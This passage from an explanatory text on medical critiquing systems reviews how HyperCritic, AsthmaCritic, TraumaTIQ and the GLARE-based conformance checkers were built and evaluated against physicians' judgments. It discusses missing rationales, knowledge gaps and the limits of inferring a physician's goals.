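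When reviewers disagree this much, the majority will sometimes be wrong, and even a perfect reviewer will then score well below 1. Suppose that 70 of 100 comments are correct and 30 are incorrect, and that the majority misjudges one in ten of each kind. It approves 63 correct comments and 3 incorrect ones, and rejects 7 correct comments and 27 incorrect ones. A reviewer who is always right would agree with 63 of the 66 approvals and 27 of the 34 rejections. That gives a sensitivity of 0.95, a specificity of 0.79 and an index of about 0.75, whereas a reviewer who made all the same mistakes as the majority would score 1.

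HyperCritic's 0.62 therefore measures how closely it agreed with this panel. It is good evidence that the program's comments were ordinary by the standards of Dutch physicians at the time, and weaker evidence that they were right. MYCIN's evaluation had the same problem. As van der Lei recalls, eight specialists found MYCIN's treatments for meningitis acceptable in 65 percent of cases, but found their colleagues' treatments acceptable in only 43 to 63 percent. Scores of this kind can show that a program is no more controversial than an expert, but finding out whether its advice is better for patients requires tracking what happens to them.

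### Records without reasons

An earlier study by van der Lei and two colleagues had asked whether even a specialist could review treatment from ELIAS records alone. A general practitioner supplied the records of five patients with hypertension, chosen to be neither the easiest nor the hardest cases. An internist with a special interest in hypertension thought aloud while reading them, and the researchers divided the remarks into 48 comments. The practitioner who had treated the patients then rated the comments, as did a panel of three other general practitioners.

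The treating practitioner found 25 comments relevant, 11 partly relevant and 12 irrelevant. In ten of his objections, he said the internist had misunderstood him. In seven he disagreed with the internist's medical reasoning, in three he accepted the principle but would have applied it differently in his practice, and in two he thought the comment made no difference to the treatment.

In one misunderstanding, the internist called some blood tests superfluous, but the patient had asked for them to rule out a rare disease that had recently killed a relative with hypertension. The internist advised treating another patient's depression before the blood pressure, but that patient had already refused psychiatric help. In a third case, he thought the starting dose of a drug was too low for hypertension, when the practitioner had prescribed it for something else.

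None of this was in the records. Physicians usually note what they did but seldom why. The designers of such systems had expected computers to issue insurance claims, not to reconstruct a physician's thinking, so they gave codes to the type of visit and the procedures and left the reasons to free text. Lawrence Weed, an American physician, had earlier proposed a record in which every entry belongs to a named problem. If a patient has both hypertension and anxiety, such a record would show whether a beta blocker was meant to treat the hypertension, the anxiety, or both. ELIAS supported this way of keeping records but did not require it.

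When the physician's reasons are missing, a checker can use a protocol in their place by assuming that the physician meant to follow it, as ONCOCIN did. But van der Lei points out that such a program can criticize the physician only for not following the protocol.

The panel of three did not detect the internist's misunderstandings, because they had the same records as he did and no way of learning that a patient had asked for a test. More than 90 percent of their reasons for objecting were that the advice was wrong, that it would not affect the treatment, or that they would apply the principle differently. Outside experts may therefore all find a comment plausible even when it rests on a false idea of what the physician was trying to do. Asking the physician helps but doesn't completely settle the matter, because this practitioner was explaining his decisions after someone had criticized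 them, and some of his explanations may have been better than his original reasons.

HyperCritic had the same problem in a worse form. One patient became agitated after 11 days on metoprolol, and the physician replaced it with pindolol. The program commented that metoprolol needs at least 14 days before anyone can judge its effect. That is true, but a physician who stops a drug because of a suspected side effect has no reason to wait to see how well it lowers blood pressure. In the same output, the program warned, more usefully, that metoprolol can in rare cases cause depression and that pindolol may do the same. This information made the 14-day comment pointless, but the program had no way of connecting the two.

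In another record, a 47-year-old man on captopril had developed a cough. His physician noted that members of his family had a similar cough, and prescribed a cough suppressant. HyperCritic generated a comment that captopril can cause a tickling cough and suggested stopping it if the physician thought it was the cause. Van der Lei remarks that the physician probably knew about this side effect, and had mentioned the family to suggest a virus. Here the record did contain a good rationale, since the patient's captopril could not explain his relatives' coughs. But even if the family's cough had been available as a code, the program would have made the same comment, because its procedure for side effects had no step for considering other explanations.

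Language models can read sentences such as the one about the family, so free text is much less of an obstacle than it was in 1990. But they cannot recover a reason that nobody wrote down. A model reviewing a chart may supply a likely reason instead, as the internist did, and be wrong in the same way.

Physicians may not welcome a comment even when it reflects a correct understanding of their intentions. The panel reached a favorable consensus on only 18 of the 48 comments in the study. These were 12 of the 17 comments on how to carry out a treatment, such as the dose and what to monitor, but only 3 of the 18 on diagnosis and 3 of the 13 on the choice of treatment. Some disagreements were about medicine. When the internist wanted to consider a narrowed kidney artery in a 48-year-old man with a blood pressure of 190/100, the treating practitioner replied that he would look for one only if the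 drugs failed, and they were working.

After the main test, 14 general practitioners rated comments from HyperCritic and the eight physicians on a five-point scale, from relevant to erroneous or harmful. On average, they rated the two similarly. They judged 65 percent of HyperCritic's comments relevant or somewhat relevant, compared with 61 to 68 percent for the physicians, and 16 percent erroneous or possibly erroneous, compared with 15 to 18 percent. But individual practitioners judged anywhere from 0 to 82 percent of HyperCritic's comments relevant.

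The practitioner at zero may have been a harsh rater who preferred "somewhat relevant" to the highest grade. Even so, the average is a poor guide to how any one physician would receive the program. This matters for a checker that comments without being asked, because a physician who finds most of its comments useless will soon stop reading the rest. Van der Lei wanted later versions to record which comments a physician kept ignoring and adapt accordingly. That would spare the physician some irritation, but it could also hide a correct comment from the physician who most needed it.

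### The patient with a head injury

HyperCritic ran only after the physician had entered a diagnosis of hypertension, and it dealt with essential hypertension, which is high blood pressure without an identifiable cause. The diagnosis is therefore partly a causal claim that the patient's pressure is not due to a diseased kidney, an adrenal tumor or another identifiable condition. To check this claim, HyperCritic had a list of the minimum tests a new patient should have, and it accepted the diagnosis if all the results were normal.

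One of the 20 patients had recently suffered a severe blow to the head that bruised the brain. Such an injury can temporarily raise blood pressure, but HyperCritic did not connect the two and did not question the diagnosis of essential hypertension. If the injury was the cause, the patient's blood pressure might have come down by itself, and the patient risked taking drugs for years for a condition that had passed. HyperCritic missed two accepted comments on diagnosis for lack of medical knowledge, and both concerned a possible cause of the patient's high blood pressure.

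The builders gave the program a model of the usual workup but no model of what can raise blood pressure. For most patients this omission doesn't matter, because the routine tests were designed to find the more common causes. Similarly, MYCIN's condition "under seven" was usually an adequate substitute for "teeth still forming". But no routine blood or urine test detects a recent blow to the head. The program confirmed that the physician had followed the procedure correctly, yet the causal explanation was still probably wrong.

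This failure is an example of brittleness, and the program gave no sign of it. It would have produced the same kind of comments on doses and monitoring for this patient as for one with a correct diagnosis. A reader could mistake the lack of an objection for approval, but the program raised none because it had no facts about head injuries. A checker with this gap would miss the same mistake in a language model's explanation.

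The builders could have fixed this particular gap by adding a single fact. But licorice, sleep apnea, contraceptive pills and many rarer things can also raise blood pressure. A program with a list of causes could have searched the record for each of them, which would have been clearly better than checking that the tests were done. It would still have accepted the wrong explanation whenever the real cause was missing from the list.

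Musen and van der Lei trace such gaps to the people who build the programs. The builders of any knowledge base choose what to include with certain cases in mind, usually the ones they see most. They also depend on experts, who cannot list everything they would notice in an unusual patient until they meet one. For programs that learn from data, Musen and van der Lei quote a 1969 warning that a program for reading heart tracings might perform excellently on a large sample of adult men but fail on women, children, or people whose hearts had adapted to high altitude.

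Builders can guard against difficulties they foresee. One of ONCOCIN's rules was to have the physician consult a specialist when a returning patient had cancer in the bone marrow and blood counts too low for treatment. A program that classifies white blood cells can put a cell that fits no category into a reject class. These measures work only on features the program records. If a builder has not thought of young red blood cells, which have a nucleus, as white cells do, the program may well count them as white cells. Musen and van der Lei knew of no tool that could detect a feature nobody had thought to include.

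The remaining option is to test on real patients, and one such test exposed the head injury. Van der Lei distinguishes between deliberate omissions, which a program's builders can tell the user about, and accidental ones, which they have to discover. He argues that no such program should go into use without a formal evaluation on real records. However, testing on twenty patients will reveal only the most common omissions, because a cause that affects one patient in 500 has about a 4 percent chance of appearing among them.

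### AsthmaCritic in daily practice

Van der Lei ended his thesis by saying that further progress required records that capture the physician's reasoning and guidelines that physicians widely accept. The Dutch College of General Practitioners had issued guidelines for asthma, and the Rotterdam group used them for a successor to HyperCritic. *AsthmaCritic* (Kuilboer, van Wijk and colleagues, 2003) describes how the group built it by expanding an existing general critiquing system. Like HyperCritic, it worked from the electronic record without asking the physician questions. It covered asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways often caused by smoking.

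AsthmaCritic went further than HyperCritic by giving practicing physicians comments while they worked. *Computed Critiquing Integrated into Daily Clinical Practice Affects Physicians’ Behavior* (Kuilboer, van Wijk and colleagues, 2006) reports a randomized trial with 40 general practitioners in 32 practices. One group used the program and the other continued as before. Both groups already had the College's guidelines, so the trial tested the effect of adding the comments.

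Kuilboer and colleagues found that the program changed how physicians monitored their patients and, to a lesser extent, how they treated them. This fits the earlier study, in which practitioners accepted most comments on how to carry out a treatment but few on which treatment to choose. A physician can usually take an extra measurement regardless of the reasons for the treatment, but changing the drug may conflict with a reason that was unavailable to the program.

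More monitoring is useful only if it leads to better care. *Asthma clinical decision support systems in primary care*, a review of 18 trials from the past decade, found that physicians generally made little use of such programs and often lost interest quickly. Some of the trials improved the process of care, for example by giving more patients a written asthma plan, but few led to meaningful improvements in asthma control, quality of life or the number of attacks.

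## TraumaTIQ: inferring what the physician was trying to do

A chest X-ray can show blood or air around the lungs, a torn diaphragm or a bullet. If a surgeon orders one for a patient with a stab wound, a checker cannot tell from the order alone what the surgeon is looking for. Without some idea of the purpose, it cannot judge whether the X-ray is necessary, premature or the wrong test. HyperCritic worked from records that omitted such reasons and commented without them. TraumaTIQ, which Gertner built at the University of Pennsylvania in the mid-1990s, tried to infer the reason from the physician's orders before commenting. Inferring a person's goals from their actions is called *plan recognition*.

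In *Reasoning about plans for effective communication of decision support*, Gertner and Webber (1996) suspected that earlier critiquing systems had failed to reach routine use partly because they were too critical. Those systems checked the actions in a plan but not the reasons for them, so they could criticize a physician who was pursuing the right goal in a different way.

### The planner behind the critic

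TraumaTIQ was an addition to TraumAID, a program that advised on the first hours of care for severe injuries, once the patient had been stabilized. *TraumAID* (Webber, Clarke and colleagues, 1990) describes a first version with 454 rules for gunshot and stab wounds to the chest and abdomen. Rules alone worked poorly when a patient needed diagnosis and treatment for several injuries at once. In the second version, the rules only set goals, such as ruling out bleeding in the abdomen, and a separate planner chose how to meet them.

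Each goal had a list of procedures in order of preference, and each procedure had one or more actions. For example, abdominal bleeding can be ruled out with a CT scan or a peritoneal lavage, in which the physician runs fluid into the abdomen through a catheter and tests it for blood. If the patient might also have a kidney injury, the planner could choose the scan because it would serve both goals. Three trauma surgeons compared TraumAID's plans with the care that 97 patients had received, without knowing which was which, and on the whole preferred the program's plans.

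Physicians did not welcome the program, even though its plans were good. When the first version ran on a laptop in an emergency room, they had to leave the bedside to use it. They also objected to seeing the entire plan, because much of it matched their own and the helpful parts were hard to find. Gertner therefore designed TraumaTIQ to comment only on significant problems. A nurse who already kept the written record would enter findings and orders into the computer. Many procedures need equipment or another room, so a comment could arrive before the procedure began, while the physician could still cancel the order.

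### How the program guessed a goal

For each order, TraumaTIQ listed every goal in TraumAID's knowledge base that the action could serve. It then sorted these goals into four groups:

1. *Relevant* goals were those TraumAID was itself pursuing for this patient.
2. *Potentially relevant* goals might become relevant after a pending result. Treating a broken rib is one, while the physician is still finding out whether the rib is broken.
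3. *Previously relevant* goals had already been met or ruled out.
4. *Irrelevant* goals were all the rest.

The program kept the goals in the highest non-empty group. Among the procedures linking the action to those goals, it preferred one that the physician had ordered in full, then one ordered in part, then the one in TraumAID's own plan. If several goals remained, it kept them all. Gertner and Webber argue in *A Bias Towards Relevance* that physicians treating patients with multiple injuries have several goals at once, so programs should not assume that a single goal explains everything, as many plan-recognition programs do.

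TraumaTIQ's inference about the physician's goal therefore depended on TraumAID's assessment of what the patient needed. Gertner calls this giving the physician "the benefit of the doubt", and justifies it by assuming that a trained physician is more likely to pursue the right goal poorly than to pursue the wrong goal. This assumption is plausible for an experienced trauma surgeon, but it is weakest in rural hospitals and on nights when no expert is on duty, and TraumAID was meant for those settings too.

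Gertner and Webber ran the method on the 584 actions in the 97 cases. TraumAID's plan already included 350 of them, and for these the program always found a goal, by design. Of the other 234, it explained 15 as a different way of meeting a relevant goal and 69 by a potentially relevant goal. It found no such explanation for 148. (The published counts leave two actions unaccounted for.)

The program therefore had a charitable explanation for about three quarters of the actions, but nobody could check whether they were correct because the case records did not include the physicians' goals. Gertner knew of no plan-recognition system that anyone had tested in this way, and planned to question physicians after each case in a later study.

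### When the physician's goal is missing

TraumAID included only the goals its builders thought physicians should pursue, but physicians also pursue others. TraumAID recommended painkillers only for a broken breastbone, because painkillers can mask symptoms that help with diagnosis. Gertner found that physicians often give them simply because the patient is in pain, so plan recognition needed "treating pain" as a goal, even though TraumAID would never have chosen it. It also needed broader goals, such as ruling out any chest injury, because physicians often order an X-ray as a routine screen with no particular injury in mind.

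A goal missing from TraumaTIQ's knowledge base could lead the program to infer a wrong goal instead of leaving the physician's reason open. If an action had several possible goals and all were irrelevant, the program stopped without choosing one. But if the knowledge base contained only one goal for the action, the program attributed that goal to the physician even when it made no sense for the patient.

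*ReCognition and Critiquing of Erroneous Agent Actions*, a paper on training for ship crises, argues for the opposite policy of working out what people wanted even when their actions are wrong. A teacher needs to know what a student was trying to do to correct the mistake. Gertner thought working this out was a poor use of computing time in an emergency, since the program would object to an unjustified order whatever the reason behind it.

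### Classes of error and their estimated harm

In the second step, plan evaluation, TraumaTIQ compared the plan it had inferred with TraumAID's. It looked for omissions, unexpected actions, wrong procedures for a relevant goal, and actions out of sequence. A physician who has not yet requested an action may be about to, so the program waited before reporting an omission unless the goal was among the most urgent. It waited two minutes for less urgent goals and five for the rest. It reported a sequence error only if the physician had requested the later action and not the earlier one.

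The program then estimated how much each error would harm the patient, based on ratings from four surgeons. The surgeons imagined themselves as the patient and rated how bad it would be to undergo each procedure or to have each injury left untreated. They refined the ratings by considering gambles. For example, if a surgeon is indifferent between certainly having a chest tube and a 20 percent chance of having the chest cut open in the emergency room, the chest tube counts as 20 percent as bad as the operation.

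| Error | Estimated harm |
|---|---|
| Omitted treatment | Harm of leaving the injury untreated, minus harm of the treatment |
| Omitted test | Half the harm of leaving the injury untreated, minus harm of the test |
| Action whose goal TraumAID has ruled out | Harm of the action |
| Premature action | Half the harm of the action |
| Wrong procedure | Difference in harm between the two plans |
| Wrong order | Depends on why the order matters |

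The halves reflect a crude assumption that a suspected injury is present half the time, since TraumAID did not calculate probabilities. For example, if an untreated injury has a harm of 60 and the test for it has a harm of 4, the program's formula gives omitting the test a harm of 30 − 4 = 26. If only one such patient in ten has the injury, the figure should be 6 − 4 = 2, which might not deserve a comment.

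TraumaTIQ used two thresholds to decide what to show the physician. It hid errors below the lower threshold, showed those between the two as comments, and showed those above the upper threshold as warnings. Gertner set the thresholds provisionally with John Clarke, a trauma surgeon on the project. In this test, those settings produced about as many comments as warnings and hid very few errors, although the filter could have cut TraumaTIQ's output much more.

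The third step, critique generation, described the remaining errors in prepared English sentences, with warnings first. TraumaTIQ did not confirm correct decisions, so physicians were meant to take silence as acceptance.

### A stab wound in the upper abdomen

Gertner replays one of the 97 cases, adding some timing that the record lacked. The patient had been stabbed just below the breastbone and was barely responsive, but was not in shock and had no signs of injury inside the abdomen. TraumAID's plan was to explore the wound, test the urine for blood and listen to the patient's breathing.

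The physician instead ordered a chest X-ray and a nasogastric aspiration, which draws out the stomach's contents through a tube in the nose. TraumaTIQ inferred that the X-ray was meant to look for air around the lungs, and called it premature because nobody had reported the breath sounds. The only reason it had for the aspiration was to rule out an injury to the esophagus. TraumAID had already dismissed that possibility, so TraumaTIQ called the aspiration unmotivated.

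The urine test followed, but the physician did not check the abdominal wall or the breath sounds for some time, and the program reported both omissions. The physician then found normal breath sounds and ordered a peritoneal lavage. TraumaTIQ inferred that the lavage was meant to check the abdominal wall, so it withdrew its comment about that omission. It recommended exploring the wound instead, and added that the physician should check for abdominal scars before any lavage.

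Next, the physician ordered observation for bleeding or infection. The program flagged this as premature while the lavage result was pending, and as unjustified once the result was negative. It also warned the physician to keep the catheter in place and repeat the lavage some hours later. Both the observation and the second lavage could catch an injury that the first lavage had missed, but the program did not connect them, so it did not treat the observation as another way of meeting a relevant goal.

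The comment on the aspiration was probably also wrong about why the physician ordered it. Gertner reports that physicians often empty the stomach before a peritoneal lavage, and this physician ordered a lavage soon afterwards. TraumAID's builders considered that preparation unnecessary and had left it out of the system. They may have been right, but a comment about the esophagus would not have persuaded a physician who was preparing for a lavage.

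### The test against three surgeons

While rating the 97 cases for the earlier study, the three surgeons had also noted individual errors. Gertner compared these notes with TraumaTIQ's comments on the same care. The program made 48.3 percent of the comments that only one surgeon had made and 70.27 percent (26 of 37) of those that two or three had made.

Agreement was better on unnecessary actions than on omissions. Even when at least two surgeons noted the same omission, TraumaTIQ reported it only about half the time. The comparison left out comments on the sequence of actions because the records did not show when physicians gave their orders.

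Seven of the 11 misses arose because TraumAID was more cautious than the surgeons about operating. In two cases, for example, the surgeons thought the physician should have operated, while TraumAID's reasoning called for explaining a mismatch between bullets and bullet holes first. In another case, two surgeons complained that a nasogastric aspiration was missing, although the record showed that the physician had done one. Gertner attributed the disagreements to differences in philosophy and did not change TraumAID's reasoning in response.

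TraumaTIQ also made many comments that none of the surgeons had made, partly because the surgeons' main task was to rate each case as a whole, and they noted individual errors only sporadically. A surgeon might also write only that a chest tube was missing, while the program would list the antibiotics and the follow-up X-ray as well. But some of the extra comments were probably false alarms, including many of those about nasogastric aspiration. The test could not distinguish the valid comments from the false alarms because the surgeons never judged the program's comments. Van der Lei's group had submitted HyperCritic's unmatched comments to its panel, and Gertner recommended a similar study for TraumaTIQ.

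The harm estimates received some support. The estimated harm of the worst error in a case weakly predicted all three surgeons' overall ratings. The total harm of all errors predicted only two surgeons' ratings, and in some cases it exceeded the harm assigned to death, the worst outcome on the scale. The harms of separate errors, such as missing a kidney injury and failing to check the abdomen for tenderness, evidently do not add up.

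*On-line assurance in the initial definitive management of multiple trauma* (Gertner, Webber and colleagues, 1997) concludes that a program could produce commentary comparable to experts' if staff recorded information in time. The evidence comes from old cases, whose physicians never saw the comments. Gertner planned a trial at the Medical College of Pennsylvania to compare comments spoken by the computer, comments relayed by the nurse, and a display of TraumAID's whole plan. Only a trial of that kind could have shown whether the comments changed what physicians did.

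### A right order for the wrong reason

TraumaTIQ's charitable interpretation of orders spares physicians some pointless objections, but it can also attribute a goal to them that they never had. Suppose a stabbed patient has weak breath sounds on the left, which suggests a collapsed lung. The surgeon overlooks this sign and orders a chest X-ray as routine preparation for an operation. TraumAID recommends the same X-ray to check for a collapsed lung, so TraumaTIQ attributes that goal to the surgeon and makes no comment. The surgeon may then start the operation before anyone has read the X-ray.

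Gertner answers that the program is meant to ensure correct action more than correct diagnosis, and that it will catch bad reasoning when that reasoning leads to a bad order. This priority is sensible when the aim is to protect the patient and the physician has little time to read. It works less well when the next order comes too late to correct, or when the physician misinterprets a result and no order reveals the mistake.

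The method is also unsuitable for judging a rationale. If a checker supplies the best available reason for an action and then finds that reason sound, it has tested only its own medical knowledge, not the physician's. The same would happen if it filled in the reasons missing from a language model's answer. An inferred goal is useful for deciding whether to question an order, but someone has to ask the physician to find out whether there was a good reason for it.

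## GLARE: checking treatment against guidelines and general medical knowledge

TraumaTIQ explained an unexpected order by inferring the physician's likely goal. Italian researchers working with GLARE, a system for computer-readable guidelines, instead searched the patient's record for a medical reason that might explain a departure from a guideline. GLARE grew out of a project that computer scientists began with a large hospital in Turin in 1997. The checkers built on it run after treatment has ended, so they cannot prevent a mistake, but they can take the whole course of care into account.

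*Conformance checking* tests whether a recorded sequence of actions fits a formal model of how care should proceed. *Conformance Verification of Clinical Guidelines in Presence of Computerized and Human-Enhanced Processes* (Bragaglia, Chesani and colleagues, 2015) divides it into three parts: the record of one case, the model, and a matching function that measures how well the record fits the model. If a rule requires a temperature reading at 3 p.m. and the nurse takes it at 3:05, a strict matching function reports a violation. Bragaglia and colleagues would prefer a graded score, perhaps 0.99 for a delay of five minutes and 0.40 for more than an hour.

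### From a guideline to a model

To build a GLARE model, someone breaks the guideline into actions and links them. Actions can follow one another, run in any order, repeat, or depend on a decision. An action can also have preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it starts, and time limits. A time limit sets the shortest and longest permitted gap between an earlier event and the start of the action:

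shortest gap ≤ start of action − time of earlier event ≤ longest gap

For example, the British guideline for hip fracture recommends surgery on the day of admission or the day after. The GLARE model represents this as a maximum gap of 36 hours.

The patient's log lists when each action started and ended, along with findings such as a fever. The program replays the log starting from the guideline's first action, which it marks as a *candidate*, meaning next in line. It marks the action as active when the log shows that staff started it, and as completed when the log shows that it ended. The following action then becomes the candidate. If staff skip an action or stop it partway, the program still moves on to the next one, because staff usually do the same.

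A log records that an action started, but seldom whether anyone checked the preconditions first. Staff also often treat the patient and fill in the record later. If a nurse enters a whole morning's work at noon and the system stores only the time of entry, the program may report delays that never happened.

### Ideal patients in ideal hospitals

According to *Conformance Checking of Executed Clinical Guidelines in Presence of Basic Medical Knowledge* (Bottrighi, Chesani and colleagues, 2012), people who write guidelines assume that the patient has only the disease in question and responds to it in a typical way. They also assume that the physician knows enough to apply the guideline properly and that the hospital has everything the guideline calls for.

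A checker that has only the guideline will therefore flag a lot of sound care as wrong. For instance, Italian hospitals routinely measure calcium and glucose in every patient admitted to an internal medicine ward. A guideline for heart attacks doesn't mention these tests, so a checker that treats every unlisted action as forbidden would report two violations for nearly every patient.

Bottrighi and colleagues added a second source, *basic medical knowledge*, which is the general medical knowledge outside the guideline that physicians use to adapt it to a patient. Three of the group's examples show how the two sources can interact:

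| Patient | Guideline | Basic medical knowledge | What the physician should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial pneumonia, allergic to penicillin | Give penicillin or a macrolide | Do not give a drug to a patient who is allergic to it | Give the macrolide |
| Shock after heavy bleeding, refuses a transfusion | Transfuse blood | Do not impose a treatment the patient refuses; a plasma expander, a fluid that restores blood volume, can replace blood | Give the plasma expander |
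| Unstable angina and advanced kidney failure | Perform coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries | Avoid it, because the contrast dye may destroy what kidney function is left | Perform it anyway |

For the patient with pneumonia, general medical knowledge only helps choose between two treatments that the guideline allows. It overrides the guideline for the patient who refuses blood, but the guideline takes priority for the patient with angina. A programmer therefore can't settle conflicts by ranking one source above the other. Bottrighi and colleagues treat both as defaults, to follow unless there is a reason not to, and leave the final judgment to a physician.

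### Replaying a heart attack with the Event Calculus

The first version used the *Event Calculus*, a logic for reasoning about what is true at each moment. An event can make a condition true, and the condition then stays true until another event ends it. A program can use a list of events and their times to work out which conditions held at any point.

Bottrighi and colleagues replay a short log of a patient with a heart attack. The guideline calls for an electrocardiogram, then a heart ultrasound, then coronary angiography. The basic medical knowledge consists of three statements: staff must deal with a threat to life at once, acute heart failure is such a threat, and a diuretic can treat it.

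The electrocardiogram runs from time 23 to 26 and the ultrasound from 31 to 48. Angiography then becomes the candidate. At time 49 the patient's heart fails, which triggers a condition called an abnormality and makes the diuretic a candidate too. Staff give the diuretic, then perform the angiography from 54 to 58.

The care was sound by both sources, but the program raised a warning because the guideline's next action was angiography and staff started something else. It raises the same warning when staff start an action without its preconditions or during an abnormality, and when they skip an action for no apparent reason. General medical knowledge allowed the program to represent the diuretic as a reasonable response, but not to withdraw the warning. Bottrighi and colleagues intended this because they wanted to detect possible departures, not judge them. A reviewer with hundreds of logs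 would still have to sort the good departures from the bad by hand.

The example also has a medical gap, because under the published rules the abnormality counts as over as soon as staff *start* treating it. If they had given the diuretic and gone straight to angiography while the patient was still struggling to breathe, the program would not have flagged the angiography.

### Adding time limits and explanations

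A later version is meant to explain departures as well as detect them. *Temporal Conformance Analysis and Explanation of Clinical Guidelines Execution* (Spiotta, Terenziani and Theseider Dupré, 2017) uses *answer set programming*. A programmer writes rules and the choices they leave open, and a general-purpose solver finds the combinations of choices that satisfy all the rules. The programmer can also tell the solver which combinations to prefer. The rules can have exceptions, which suits guidelines because most recommendations hold only for the usual patient.

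Each rule of basic medical knowledge has a trigger, such as a symptom, and one instruction. The instruction can be to take an action, avoid it, delay it while a condition lasts, or delay it for a fixed time. A medical terminology links general terms to specific ones, so a rule about leg pain also applies to a patient whose record mentions pain in the left thigh.

When a rule is triggered, the program considers several ways staff might have combined it with the guideline. They might have given an extra treatment before the rest of the guideline, after it, or alongside it, with the guideline's time limits either in force or suspended. They might also have abandoned the guideline or ignored the rule. Each combination of these choices gives one possible reading of the log. The program counts the discrepancies in each reading and keeps the one with the fewest. If two are tied, it keeps the one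 in which staff followed more recommendations.

### A broken hip and a cough

Spiotta and colleagues consider a patient who arrives with a broken hip, a fever and a cough. The guideline requires surgery within 36 hours and rehabilitation to begin the day after surgery. Two rules of basic medical knowledge also apply. Rule R1 is to check for a chest infection with an X-ray if a patient has a fever and a cough, and to treat any infection with antibiotics. Rule R2 is to delay hip rehabilitation while the patient has leg pain.

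Staff take the X-ray, decide on antibiotics and operate after the 36-hour limit. The patient then has leg pain from hour 55 to hour 143, and rehabilitation starts at hour 146, several days late.

For the rehabilitation, the program compares three readings:

1. Staff ignored R2. Only the guideline's limit applies, and rehabilitation began too late, so there is one discrepancy.
2. Staff followed R2 in place of the guideline's limit. Rehabilitation could begin at any time after hour 143, and it did, so there is no discrepancy.
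3. Staff tried to follow both. No starting time satisfies both, so they should have dropped rehabilitation altogether, and there is one discrepancy.

The program selects the second reading and reports that R2 explains the delay. The verdicts on the whole case are as follows:

| Departure from the guideline | Explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray, treatment decision and antibiotics | R1, because of the fever and cough | Explained |
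| Surgery after 36 hours | Staff were treating another problem under R1 | Explained |
| Rehabilitation at hour 146 | R2, because of the leg pain | Explained |
| The same late rehabilitation in a patient without leg pain | None | Started too late |

This clearly improves on the earlier version, which would have raised a warning for the antibiotics. If the explanations are good enough, a reviewer could skip the explained departures and concentrate on the rest.

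### What the rules can excuse

The explanation for the late surgery is weaker than the one for the late rehabilitation. R2 specifies both the action to delay and the condition that justifies the delay. R1 includes only the X-ray and the antibiotics, and the program classifies the late operation as justified because another treatment was under way. A surgeon might well wait until the antibiotics have had time to work, but Spiotta and colleagues note that the program could represent that reason only if surgery had an explicit precondition.

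They also acknowledge that the program can always count a delay as explained if staff were giving some other treatment that a rule had triggered. For example, if the knowledge base had a rule for treating athlete's foot, the program could count a week's wait for hip surgery as explained because the patient was using a foot cream. It doesn't assess whether the second problem was serious enough to justify the delay, or even relevant to it.

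More rules make this worse. The program may always assume that staff ignored a rule, which leaves the number of discrepancies as it was before anyone added the rule. If D(K) is the smallest number of discrepancies in a log under a set of rules K, and someone adds a rule r, then

D(K + r) ≤ D(K)

A new rule can therefore remove discrepancies but never add one. If a hospital kept adding rules, its records would appear to conform better and better while its care stayed the same. If a patient with a fever and a cough never had a chest X-ray, the omission would not count as a discrepancy, though an attentive reviewer could still notice it because the explanation lists the rules the program assumed staff had ignored.

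Deciding which rules belong in the second source is also hard. Bottrighi and colleagues accept that nobody can write down all basic medical knowledge, and they propose encoding only the part that bears on the guideline in use. Someone must then predict which other problems the guideline's patients will have, and the same difficulty left HyperCritic without any facts about head injuries. The line between the two sources is partly a matter of choice. The British hip guideline itself lists acute chest infection among the conditions to check for and treat before surgery, but Spiotta and colleagues moved it to the second source for the sake of the example.

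Like the goals that TraumaTIQ inferred, the program's explanation may not be the physician's reason. If the only physiotherapist had been on vacation that week and nobody had considered the patient's leg pain, the log and the verdict would have been the same. Spiotta and colleagues describe their results only as possible explanations and do not evaluate whether the treatment was appropriate.

Spiotta and colleagues measured the program's running time on artificial guidelines with 25 to 100 actions and up to 120 rules. The solver took between 0.2 seconds and about four minutes per log, and matching the medical terms took roughly another minute. That is fast enough for reviewing past cases, but the test did not show whether physicians would accept the explanations or how often the program would justify a real mistake. One way to measure the latter would be to run the program on logs with known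 mistakes and count how many it justifies.

The program also stops checking a case if it finds that staff could not have carried out an action in line with every recommendation, because the guideline doesn't specify how to continue from there. This is reasonable, but the program may therefore check the treatment of the most complicated patients least.

### Two guidelines for one patient

The first assumption, that a patient has only one disease, is false for many patients. Each computer-readable guideline covers a specific disease, so a program for patients with several diseases has to detect interactions between the actions that different guidelines recommend (Andolina, Guazzone and colleagues, 2022).

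Suppose a woman takes warfarin, which slows blood clotting, because a guideline for her irregular heartbeat recommends it. She then develops a bladder infection, for which a second guideline recommends trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens the effect of warfarin. If her physician follows both guidelines, she could bleed dangerously. A checker that compared her record with each guideline separately would miss the interaction.

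*Conformance analysis for comorbid patients in Answer Set Programming* (Piovesan, Terenziani and Theseider Dupre, 2020) extended the approach to patients with more than one condition. Besides the guidelines and the log, the program uses knowledge of how recommended actions can interact and how a physician can manage each interaction. It reports departures from the guidelines that managing an interaction does not explain, and interactions that nobody managed. If the woman's physician chose a different antibiotic, the departure from the bladder guideline would be explained. If she received both drugs and no extra clotting tests, the program should report an unmanaged interaction, even though her physician had followed both guidelines.

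This kind of explanation is harder to apply too broadly, because it requires a specific interaction between two treatments, not just the presence of a second treatment. It also lets the program detect problems that a check against the guidelines alone would miss. But the program can only find interactions that someone has entered.

Merhej, Schockaert and colleagues use the same logic before treatment starts. Their paper, *Generating Conflict-Free Treatments for Patients with Comorbidity using ASP*, proposes a method that detects conflicts between the treatments for a patient's diseases and repairs them to produce a combined plan. This could prevent harm that a review after treatment can only record.

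### Checking the guideline's intentions

A checker can also allow good departures from a guideline by considering what the guideline is meant to achieve. *The Asgaard Project* (Shahar, Miksch and Johnson, 1998) presents Asbru, a language in which guideline writers record intentions as well as actions. An intention is a pattern over time that the physician should achieve, maintain or avoid.

In one example, a diabetic patient has high blood sugar at bedtime for the second time in a week. The guideline calls for raising the dose of insulin before dinner, but the physician instead advises the patient to eat fewer carbohydrates at dinner. A checker that compared only actions would flag the difference. However, the guideline also records the intention behind its action, which is to avoid more than two such episodes a week. Insulin lowers blood sugar and carbohydrates raise it, so eating fewer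 carbohydrates serves the same purpose, and the program accepts the change.

This judgment depends on causal facts about insulin and carbohydrates. GLARE's rule R2, by contrast, links leg pain to a delay but does not include what could go wrong if the patient exercised. An intention-based checker is therefore better able to assess a treatment that its builders did not list, as long as they have recorded what the treatment does.

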